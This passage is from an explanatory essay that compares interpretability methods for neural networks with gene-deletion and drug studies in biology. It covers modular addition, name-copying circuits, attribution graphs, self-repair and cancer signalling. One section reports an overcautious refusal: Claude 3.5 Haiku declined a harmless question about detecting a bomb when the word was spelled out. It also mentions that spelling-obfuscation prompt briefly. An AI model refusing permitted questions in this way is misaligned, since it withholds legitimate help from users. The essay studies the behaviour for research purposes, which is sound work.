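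The clue to the trained network's method was that its activations rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It does this at five frequencies, each of which sets how far the angle turns when the number increases by 1. At one frequency, the angle turns by 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees. Leaving out whole turns, 100 lands at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees, so their sum should land at 210.3 degrees.

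The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine. To combine two angles it uses a standard trigonometric identity, where *w* is the angle per step:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 100 + 50 the right-hand side is (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The last part of the network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This equals 1 if *c* has the same angle as the sum, as 37 does.

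One frequency is not enough to separate 37 from 45, which lands only 3 degrees away and scores 0.998. But at another of the five frequencies, 45 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If the network weighted all five equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

Few explanations in biology account for as much of a system's behaviour as this one. Nanda and colleagues tested it by replacing the activations of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas, each a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency. The network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3 percent, and it still got the same sums right. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously harmed its performance, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 percent. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency.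 The network did better when restricted to those directions, and worse than uniform guessing without them.

The account also helped explain the jump. The circuit, as measured by those five frequencies, began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, before performance on unseen sums suddenly improved. But the researchers took the frequencies from the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

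Networks with other depths and prime numbers of hours gave broadly similar results. But the account does not cover every network that can do these sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to different circuits.

Multiplication on the same kind of clock looked much messier at first, because networks seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had been analysing them with the wrong mathematics. Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power of the same base. On a clock with seven hours, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In terms of these exponents, a few frequencies stood out, the neurons fell into groups by frequency, and the network turned out to be doing addition again, this time on the exponents.

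### Indirect object identification

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most people would. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

The circuit finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. These include induction heads, which here mark a repetition rather than predict the next word. A second group of heads passes this signal to the end of the sentence, where it stops a third group, the name movers, from drawing on "John". The name movers copy "Mary" to the output instead.

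The signal mostly consists of the position of the first "John" rather than the name. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in activity from other sentences. When they changed the position the signal pointed to, the model's preference for "Mary" dropped by almost as much as when they disrupted the second group of heads directly. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8 percent of that drop.

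They then ran the circuit on its own by replacing the activations of all the other heads with averages from sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. "Mary" led "John" by an average of 3.56 points in the whole model, and the lead changed by 0.46 with only the circuit running, which gives a faithfulness score of 87 percent.

This number can easily look better than it is. The researchers left all the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The score also covers only the choice between two names. On average the model gave the correct name a probability of 49 percent, so it often gave other words substantial probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this task as a test bed, found that GPT-2 small answered 79.7 percent of the paper's prompts correctly.

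The circuit also failed a stricter test. If it contains every head that matters, then removing some of its heads should hurt the circuit and the whole model equally. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that broke this rule and found some whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09 points, partly because the model has backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing.

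Even so, the explanation led to a good prediction. If the model rules out a name because it occurs twice, repeating "Mary" too should make it choose the wrong name more often. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a mention of John instead, which made the text equally long, lowered the rate to 0.4 percent. The researchers point out that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that some heads responded to the second "Mary" in ways they had not studied.

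### Attribution graphs

An attention head is a large part that may do many unrelated jobs, so later work has looked for circuits made of features. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which replace an MLP with a wider layer where only a few units are active at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a single substitute for all of a model's MLPs and used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the answer on one prompt.

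They trained the substitute to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, with a penalty for using many features at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token, and its reconstruction error was around 22 percent. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add whatever the substitute missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy from the model which tokens each attention head drew on. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.

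Holding the attention fixed makes influence easy to calculate. One feature's contribution to another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them, and the contributions add up. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and connects with a weight of 3 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 6. If a feature for capitals contributes the remaining 4, Texas supplies 60 percent of the input. The researchers trace these contributions back from the answer to the prompt and discard the minor ones, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

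The finished graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Researchers test it by changing features in the real model and observing the effects. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They had sorted and labelled the features before measuring any effects. California features taken from a separate prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features mostly unchanged, but the model no longer named a capital. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

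In a rhyming test, the model continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had guessed that the model would choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". This kind of change had no effect at other positions.

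They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. In one poem, the "rabbit" features produced a line about "a timid hare". The group found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the substitute lacks the right features.

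The best evidence that a feature does the same job in different settings comes from arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two routes, one that estimates the sum at about 92 and another that uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5, to get 95. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

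All these cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method gave insight, and even there it is hard to know how much of the behaviour the researchers have explained. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how well their simplified diagrams reproduce the answer, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics.

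The substitute also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain them. On a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends in "Aunt", the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the score for "Sally" as the next word. It doesn't show the match between the two "Aunt"s, which the older account of induction heads explains. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds these attention computations to the graphs, which let the group confirm some hypotheses it couldn't test before.

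Error nodes can also hide important parts of the computation. When the model refused a garbled request for malicious software, the researchers could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. The graphs show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. For example, a famous name switches off the model's features for declining to answer a question.

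Finally, the substitute may reach the right output in a different way than the model does. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both and found that the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged more with every further layer.

### A prediction and a control

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a graph that predicted a behaviour before anyone had seen it. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that spelled out "B O M B" and asked how to make one, but the word "make" had hardly any influence in the graph. This suggested that the model would also refuse if the user spelled out the word and asked how to detect a bomb. It did, replying that it would not give advice about creating explosives. With "bomb" spelled normally, it answered the question about detection with sensible safety advice.

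The researchers had expected the odd spelling to make the model slightly more willing to help, and the graph showed that they were wrong. They had predicted the behaviour but could not explain why the spelling mattered, because the path they traced through the graph ended in error nodes.

Newer work has looked more closely at what an intervention proves. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration by the AI company Goodfire on the open model Qwen3-32B. The model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons it had found with an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba", an intermediate step in solving the riddle. Removing 18 random neurons made little difference.

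A comparison with random neurons is sensible but can still mislead. Yavuz picked out 12 neurons in a much smaller model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This doesn't show that the chosen neurons store the answer, because the lead barely changed when Yavuz gave them the activations they had on questions about other capitals. They do nearly the same thing on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relies on, rather than information about a particular capital.

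Yavuz tested riddles like Goodfire's by copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked that step above the right answer. Random neurons never had this effect, and often a few of the 12 were enough. The same neurons also worked when Yavuz rephrased a riddle, but they were much weaker on other riddles, so the neurons would have to be identified again for each new riddle.

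### Small networks, narrow tasks or known algorithms?

| Case | Predicts a new intervention | Holds in other settings | Accounts for how much | Allows building or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes, a new architecture let one-layer models learn from context | Yes on random tokens, but removing the top head matters little in GPT-2 | Almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models; unclear in large ones | Partly, through the new architecture |
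| Modular addition | Yes, when parts are removed, but not when the jump will come | Other depths and primes, but not all training settings | Nearly everything | Partly, formulas replaced 433 of 512 neurons |
| Indirect object identification | Yes, a repeated "Mary" causes errors | Only partly understood on those new sentences | 87 percent of the lead, with all MLPs left running | Not attempted |
| Dallas to Austin | Yes, California features give "Sacramento" | Yes with other states; places that are not states can need a stronger push | Not measured, and a shortcut also contributes | Changes the answer, but repairs nothing |
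| Rhyme planning | Yes, in 70 percent of cases | Planned words found in about half of poems | Not measured | Changes the line, but repairs nothing |
| Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, 1995 becomes 1998 | Yes, from sums to citations | Not measured | Changes the answer, but repairs nothing |
| Spelled-out "bomb" | Yes, the model refuses a harmless question | Yes, in a reworded question | Little, since the cause is unknown | Not attempted |

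Most of these explanations passed the first test, but none clearly passed the last. Nobody has yet used one to fix a fault, as doctors did with BCL11A, or to build a working circuit from scratch, as researchers did with curve detectors.

The most complete explanations come from the smallest networks, but those networks also had the simplest tasks, so we can't easily tell whether size or task mattered more. Addition allows a rough comparison. In the one-layer network, five frequencies explain almost everything the network does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found several approximate methods working in parallel and could trace only part of the process. Size may not fully explain this difference, because the small network learned only addition, while the large one also had to learn many other tasks.

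All the successes involved narrow tasks. In nearly every case the researchers studied one type of prompt and could judge the result by a single word or number. This is partly because of the tasks they chose to study. Wang and colleagues picked their task because a simple procedure could solve it, so their success is weak evidence about tasks for which nobody can think of such a procedure.

Researchers did not always need to know the algorithm beforehand. Nanda and colleagues worked theirs out from regular patterns in the activations, and the planned rhymes contradicted the first guess of the researchers who found them. But each algorithm was short enough to write down once someone had found it, and researchers were much more likely to find it if it used familiar mathematics. The network's method for modular multiplication was simple, but it looked too tangled to understand until researchers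 analyzed it in terms of exponents.

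## Why can removing a part change nothing?

Biologists and interpretability researchers both learn what a part does mainly by removing it. But many removals have no visible effect, even when the part was doing something. Another part may do the same job, or the rest of the system may adjust to the loss.

### Engines, sails and oars

A boat with two identical engines can lose one and still reach the harbour. This is redundancy, in which duplicate parts do the same job in the same way. A boat with sails and oars can also lose either, but sails don't work without wind and oars are impractical on a long crossing. This is degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job in some settings but behave differently in others. Both examples come from *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a review of the immune system.

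Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) argued in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from the genetic code, where the triplets CAC and CAU both stand for histidine, to whole populations. They also argued that evolution by natural selection both requires degeneracy and inevitably produces it.

The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because dirty fuel stops both engines but doesn't affect the oars. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, point out that nobody can tell redundancy from degeneracy by watching a system in a single setting, because the parts behave alike there in both cases. They cite two versions of a nerve circuit that drives the grinding teeth in a crab's stomach. Both work equally well under normal conditions. One disturbance makes them behave differently but another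 does not, so even a test in a new setting can miss the difference.

Compensation happens when the remaining parts change after one is lost, restoring some of the lost function. If one of a boat's two engines fails, for example, the crew might run the other harder. *Systematic triple-mutant analysis uncovers functional connectivity between pathways involved in chromosome regulation* describes a case in yeast. In cells lacking both Asf1 and Cac1, two proteins that help to package DNA, a third protein, Rdh54, attaches more strongly to the packaged DNA and makes up for the loss. Unlike a spare engine, which is there before anything breaks, compensation starts only after the loss, so what experimenters see can depend on how soon they look.

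### Deleting every gene in yeast

One of the most thorough removal experiments in biology used baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes. In 2002, Giaever, Chu and colleagues described in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* a collection of mutants that each lacked one gene. Each mutant had two short stretches of DNA in place of the missing gene, which served as bar codes, so the researchers could grow thousands of mutants together in one flask and count the bar codes over time. The more a gene mattered for growth, the faster its mutant's bar codes disappeared.

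Researchers deleted 5,916 yeast genes one at a time, and only 18.7 percent proved essential in a warm broth rich in glucose. About 15 percent of the surviving mutants grew slowly in that broth, and the rest grew normally.

Duplicate genes explain only a little of this. Among the non-essential genes, 8.5 percent had a close relative elsewhere in the yeast genome, compared with 1 percent of the essential ones. The difference fits the idea that a duplicate can protect against a deletion, but more than nine tenths of the non-essential genes had no close relative. The true share with a close relative is probably somewhat higher, because the collection left out some of the closest duplicates. For example, the genes for the main pumps that remove sodium from the cell were too similar to target one at a time.

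Even related genes are not always interchangeable. Yeast survives the loss of either GPD1 or GPD2, a pair of related genes. But in a concentrated solution of sorbitol, which draws water out of the cell, mutants without GPD1 grew poorly, while those without GPD2 did not. The pair is therefore degenerate rather than redundant, in the terms used above.

Many other genes looked dispensable because the mutants were grown in rich broth. A cell that can absorb amino acids from its surroundings has little use for the genes that make them. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues, 2008) reports 1,144 growth tests on the deletion mutants with various chemicals and environmental stresses, in which 97 percent of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. Some of those effects may be small, and a gene that matters in one test out of a thousand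 is hardly central to the cell. Still, the result suggests that few genes do nothing, and that the first explanation to try for a harmless deletion is the choice of test.

Looking for the genes that become more active in a given condition would be a much easier way to find the ones that matter there, but it mostly doesn't work. When Giaever's group checked this in yeast, fewer than 7 percent of the genes whose activity rose on galactose were needed for optimal growth there. In sorbitol the figure was 0.34 percent. Many of the genes that the yeast did need showed no significant change in activity.

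### Deleting genes in pairs

When either of two genes is enough to keep a cell growing, knocking out one gene at a time misses both. Removing either one alone causes no measured damage, although removing both kills the cell.

To find such pairs, geneticists compare the growth of a double mutant with what they would expect if the two genes had nothing to do with each other. They measure fitness as the mutant's growth relative to normal yeast. If losing A leaves 90 percent of normal growth and losing B leaves 80 percent, losing both should leave 80 percent of 90 percent, which is 72 percent. The interaction score is the difference between the actual and the expected result:

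interaction = fitness without A and B − (fitness without A × fitness without B)

The table gives the scores for three simple arrangements.

| How the two genes work | Without A | Without B | Expected without both | Actual without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do unrelated jobs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| They are two steps in one chain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | +0.16 |

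In the last row, the first deletion has already broken the chain, so the second does no further harm. A negative score therefore suggests that each gene can compensate for the other's loss, while a positive score suggests that the genes depend on each other. Real pairs can get either score for other reasons, though.

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, measured this by using an automated system to cross mutants, producing more than 23 million double mutants. For essential genes, which they could not delete, they used versions that work poorly at higher temperatures. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. An average gene had negative interactions with around 100 others, or 2 percent of those tested.

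Most of these interactions only slow the cell down. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2018) estimates that about 10,000 pairs of genes are harmless to lose separately but fatal to lose together, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible pairs of non-essential genes. So for most of the genome, losing a dispensable gene makes the cell somewhat more sensitive to the loss of many others, rather than dependent on a single backup gene.

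The double deletions also helped biologists work out what individual genes do. Genes that work together tend to interact with the same partners, so an unfamiliar gene's list of partners is a clue to what it does. Costanzo's group noticed that the list for a little-known essential gene resembled those of genes that cut and finish the ends of messenger RNA. They then found that yeast with a faulty version of the gene made widespread errors in that process.

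The obstacle is the number of combinations. With 6,000 genes, there are about 18 million pairs (6,000 × 5,999 / 2) and about 36 billion triples (6,000 × 5,999 × 5,998 / 6). Building every pair took impressive automation, and nobody will build every triple.

Kuzmin's group made a sample of 195,666 triple mutants, about five in every million. A triple mutant may be sick just because two of its three deletions interact, so the group subtracted the part that the pairs already explained. If *f* stands for fitness and *e* for the interaction score of a pair, the score for three genes is:

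*f*(ABC) − *f*(A)*f*(B)*f*(C) − *e*(AB)*f*(C) − *e*(AC)*f*(B) − *e*(BC)*f*(A)

If any one of three genes is enough to keep the cell alive, all single and double mutants are healthy and all the terms for pairs are zero. The triple mutant is dead, so the score is 0 − 1 = −1. Testing only single and double mutants would not have revealed this group.

The sample contained 3,196 negative three-gene interactions, which were usually weaker than two-gene interactions. About two thirds of them worsened a problem that a double mutant already had. The group estimated that yeast has about 100 times as many three-gene interactions as two-gene ones. One of its leaders, Chad Myers, suggested in the University of Minnesota's *First-ever study of triple gene combinations could help predict risk of disease* (2018) that there are at least 10 to 100 times as many fatal triples as fatal pairs.

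### When a mutant copes better than a silenced gene

Biologists can also silence a gene temporarily by blocking or destroying its messenger RNA. Silencing sometimes does more harm than a knockout, even though it usually leaves some of the gene's product behind and a knockout removes all of it.

Rossi and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, studied a zebrafish gene called egfl7. Silencing it caused severe defects in the blood vessels, but most fish with a mutated copy looked normal. To test whether the silencing molecules were simply toxic, the group injected them into the mutants. A toxic side effect should have harmed the mutants as much as normal fish, but the mutants were much less sensitive. The silencing had therefore worked mostly by blocking egfl7, and the mutants had compensated for its loss. They were producing more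 of the related proteins called emilins, while the silenced fish were not. Supplying emilins to the silenced fish partly rescued them.

*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy et al., 2019) identified a trigger for this response. Many mutations leave the cell with a faulty messenger RNA, which it breaks down. That breakdown raises the activity of genes with similar sequences. Mutants engineered to produce no messenger RNA from the damaged gene did not show this increase, and they had worse defects. The result of a knockout can thus depend on how the researcher disabled the gene, even if the protein is missing either way.

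Temporary silencing sometimes reveals a function that permanent removal hides, but in other cases the temporary method is the misleading one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region soon recovers its song. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream regions that rely on normal input, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much the bird needs the silenced region to sing.

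### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Interpretability researchers ran into the same difficulty as soon as they began testing circuits closely. In their 2022 study of sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the attention heads that copy the right name to the output. They expected the model to fail, but its preference for the right name fell by only about 5 percent. Other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name instead.

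GPT-2 may have learned to cope with missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. But dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found compensation in a language model trained without it. When the researchers removed attention layers while the model was recalling facts, later layers made up for some of the loss.

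A network's weights do not change during an ablation, so it cannot regrow or relearn what was removed. The later parts carry out the same calculation as before on altered inputs, which can sometimes look like a repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a word's score when earlier parts already favour the word and it has appeared in the text. Suppose a name mover adds 3 points to "Mary" and this later head subtracts 1. Removing the name mover also removes the subtraction, so the score for "Mary" falls by 2 points rather than 3. The name mover then looks a third less important than it was, even though nothing has replaced it.

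*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such effects in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Part of it came from a routine step near the output that rescales the model's activity to a standard size. When a head is removed, this step can enlarge the contributions that remain, making up for as much as 30 percent of the head's direct contribution.

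These studies also suggested a way to detect self-repair. A researcher can calculate how much a head adds directly to the score of the right answer, then remove the head and see how much the score falls. If the score falls by less than the head was adding, later parts have made up the difference. This works for heads that write straight to the output, but not for heads that affect it only through other parts.

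### Is there only one circuit to find?

If either of two parts can do a job, an account that mentions only one may pass every test. Researchers often search for circuits with an algorithm that removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose loss makes a difference. When two connections are interchangeable, the algorithm discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has become necessary. Testing them in the opposite order would produce a different circuit.

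*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined this problem in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. All of these circuits and interpretations met the usual standards for a good explanation.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers searched for circuits separately with rare, common and intermediate tokens. They ran three searches in each of five conditions for each model, which produced 75 circuits. Circuits for rare tokens were larger than the others and contained different connections, which looked like evidence that the models handle rare tokens differently.

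But when Makou's group tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, the connections that had seemed specific to one kind helped with the others too. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the conditions achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token turned up different circuits. The group also trained small networks on a task that required two separate methods, and its tests did find the difference there.

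They compare their result to degeneracy in biology. It could equally be redundancy under the definitions used here, because nobody has found a setting where the alternative circuits behave differently.

The way researchers score a circuit can hide the problem. When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection from its parts, including those the search discarded. Makou's group found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with testing only the chosen connections. A high faithfulness score may therefore depend heavily on connections the explanation leaves out.

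Yavuz started with 12 neurons that could change a model's answer to a riddle and asked how few of them would be enough. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the riddle about *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that made "Simba" more likely than "Scar" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

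This can happen without redundancy. If six neurons each take 1 point off the right answer's lead and that lead is 2.5 points, any three of them are enough to erase it, so the six contain two separate groups that both work. If the lead is 5.5 points, all six are needed. The neurons behave the same way in both cases, and only the size of the lead differs. Yavuz's results are consistent with this. Separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a small lead but in only 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves less weight than the general trend.

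Different networks can also learn different methods for the same task. The network that added numbers on a 113-hour clock turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with a trigonometric identity. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) called this method the clock and found that other networks use a second one, the pizza.

In the pizza method, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. At the frequency used earlier, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees. Their midpoint lies at an angle of 105.15 degrees, halfway between the two, and doubling that gives 210.3 degrees, the angle for 37, which is the right answer. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can read the sum from the line, as if the circle were a pizza cut into slices.

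The pizza method gets a weak signal from two points on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. For example, 54 + 50 and 100 + 4 both make 104, but at this frequency the midpoint for 100 and 4 is 94 percent of the way from the centre to the edge, while the midpoint for 54 and 50 is only 1 percent of the way. The method therefore gets a strong signal from 100 + 4 and almost none from 54 + 50, so it needs other frequencies to handle 54 + 50. The clock method gets an equally strong signal from both pairs. A network using either method can get every sum right, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but the way the signal varies between pairs does.

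Which method a network learned depended partly on its design. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method, and networks that had to give both numbers equal attention learned the pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the two are versions of one more abstract algorithm. If that is right, these networks share a single explanation at the abstract level but not at a more detailed one. The abstract explanation is enough for someone who wants to know how such networks add, but someone who needs to edit a particular network needs the detailed one.

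### Overlapping parts are not always backups

Geneformer is a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in one of its layers, set each of 4,065 features to zero in turn, and recorded the effects on features in three later layers. This produced nearly 1.4 million significant effects, and only eight features had none. Earlier work had traced 30 features per layer, chosen because they matched known biology. Of the 20 features with the most effects, 8 matched no known pathway, so the earlier selection would have missed them.

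Kendiukhov also removed features together. In 20 pairs, the joint effect was typically 74% of the sum of the separate effects. In seven triplets of features from the same biological pathway, it averaged 59%. If removing any one feature has an effect of 1, then removing two has an effect of about 1.5 rather than 2, and removing three has an effect of about 1.8 rather than 3.

Kendiukhov calls this massive redundancy, but yeast genes that back each other up show the opposite pattern. If either of two parts is enough, removing both does more damage than the sum of the separate removals. In Geneformer, removing several features together nearly always did less damage than that sum, and the joint effect exceeded it in only 0.14 percent of the measurements on triplets. That looks more like the third row of the table above, where the first removal has already done most of the harm. It would also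 fit features carrying overlapping information that later layers combine.

Researchers use the word "redundancy" in more than one way, which causes part of the confusion. Paclet and Duprat measure it by adding up what each part contributes separately and subtracting what the whole group contributes. For the three Geneformer features, this gives 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, which counts as redundancy. For two genes where either is enough, it gives 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as synergy, although a geneticist would call those genes redundant. Before drawing any conclusion from a report of redundancy, it helps to check whether removing the parts together had a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

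The overlap in Geneformer may also not reflect shared biological functions. One other triplet combined features from different pathways, and its ratio was 0.56, slightly lower than for the triplets of related features. One triplet is weak evidence, but if unrelated features overlap just as much, perhaps the effect of any large disturbance levels off as it grows, whatever the features represent.

### What an ablation can establish

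If ablating a part breaks a behaviour, the network needed that part for the prompts tested, given the activity the researcher put in its place. The result doesn't show what the part does, as Yavuz's experiment with questions about capital cities demonstrated. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first stating what operation a part is supposed to perform. The researcher can then predict which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should not.

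If an ablation changes nothing, the only safe conclusion is that the remaining parts were enough in that setting. The yeast results suggest repeating the removal under many other conditions, which is how Hillenmeyer and colleagues found effects for almost every gene. They also suggest removing several parts at once.

Removing parts together can also show how they depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make after a short delay. Neurons on both sides of the brain were active while the mice waited. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either side could therefore hold the plan and restore it to the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

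Such experiments are much faster in networks than in yeast. The deletion collection took from 1998 to 2002 to build and, according to *The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014), contains more than 21,000 strains. Kendiukhov's single removals took 17.7 hours of computing. But the number of combinations grows as fast in networks as in yeast. The 4,065 features form 8.3 million pairs and 11 billion triples. At the same speed, testing every pair would take about four years and testing every triple more than 5,000. More computers would help with the pairs, but testing groups of four or five would still take too long.

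Denoising, the form of activation patching that restores parts one at a time, needs only one test per part to find every part that is enough by itself, including those that single removals miss. Biologists rarely have this option because they can't disable everything in a cell and add back one gene, although test-tube experiments with purified parts come close.

Removing and restoring parts one at a time can still miss a part's role. Suppose a behaviour survives if part A works, or if parts B and C both work. Removing any one of the three changes nothing. After all three are removed, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but restoring B or C alone does not. A researcher who ran all of these single-part tests would conclude that A produces the behaviour by itself and that B and C are irrelevant. Removing A and B together would reveal the mistake, but only if someone had a reason to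 test that pair.

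## Why does a part's effect depend on its surroundings?

Even when removing or blocking a part has a clear effect, the effect can differ in another cell or on another kind of prompt. For example, a drug that blocks a single mutated protein worked well in one cancer but hardly at all in another with the same mutation.

### One mutation in two cancers

BRAF is a kinase in a chain of signals that triggers cell division. Growth factors outside the cell activate receptors on its surface, such as EGFR. The receptor activates the protein RAS, RAS activates BRAF, and BRAF activates another kinase, MEK. The mutation V600E changes one amino acid in BRAF and leaves the protein permanently active, so the cell keeps dividing even without growth factors. This mutation or a similar one occurs in about half of melanomas, a type of skin cancer, and in around a tenth of colorectal cancers that have spread.

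The drug vemurafenib blocks the mutated form of BRAF. *Improved survival with vemurafenib in melanoma with BRAF V600E mutation* (Chapman and colleagues, 2011) compared it with a standard chemotherapy drug in 675 patients with advanced melanoma. Tumours shrank enough to count as a response in 48 percent of patients on vemurafenib and 5 percent of those on chemotherapy. After six months, 84 percent of the vemurafenib group were alive, compared with 64 percent of the chemotherapy group.

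Researchers had good reasons to expect the same in colorectal cancer. The mutation appears early in the disease, it can start such tumours in mice, and blocking it had stopped colorectal cancer cells from growing in the laboratory. But in *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib* (Kopetz, Desai and colleagues, 2015), only one of the 21 patients given the drug responded. The median time before the cancer grew again or the patient died was 2.1 months.

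With so few patients, the true response rate could have been as high as 24 percent, but that is still only half the rate in melanoma. The drug reached similar levels in the blood of both groups, so poor absorption doesn't explain the difference. Nearly all the colorectal patients had already received chemotherapy, which might have left them with tumours that were harder to treat. However, vemurafenib also worked well in melanoma patients whose earlier treatment had failed.

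### The part that the explanation left out

To find other kinases that were keeping the cancer cells alive, Prahallad and colleagues silenced kinases in cells treated with vemurafenib (*Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR*, 2012). Silencing EGFR made the drug work notably better.

The chain of signals that includes BRAF normally restrains its own receptors, such as EGFR. When vemurafenib blocks BRAF, that restraint weakens, EGFR becomes more active, and the cell keeps dividing. This compensation depends on the type of cell. Melanoma cells make little EGFR, so they have little to activate.

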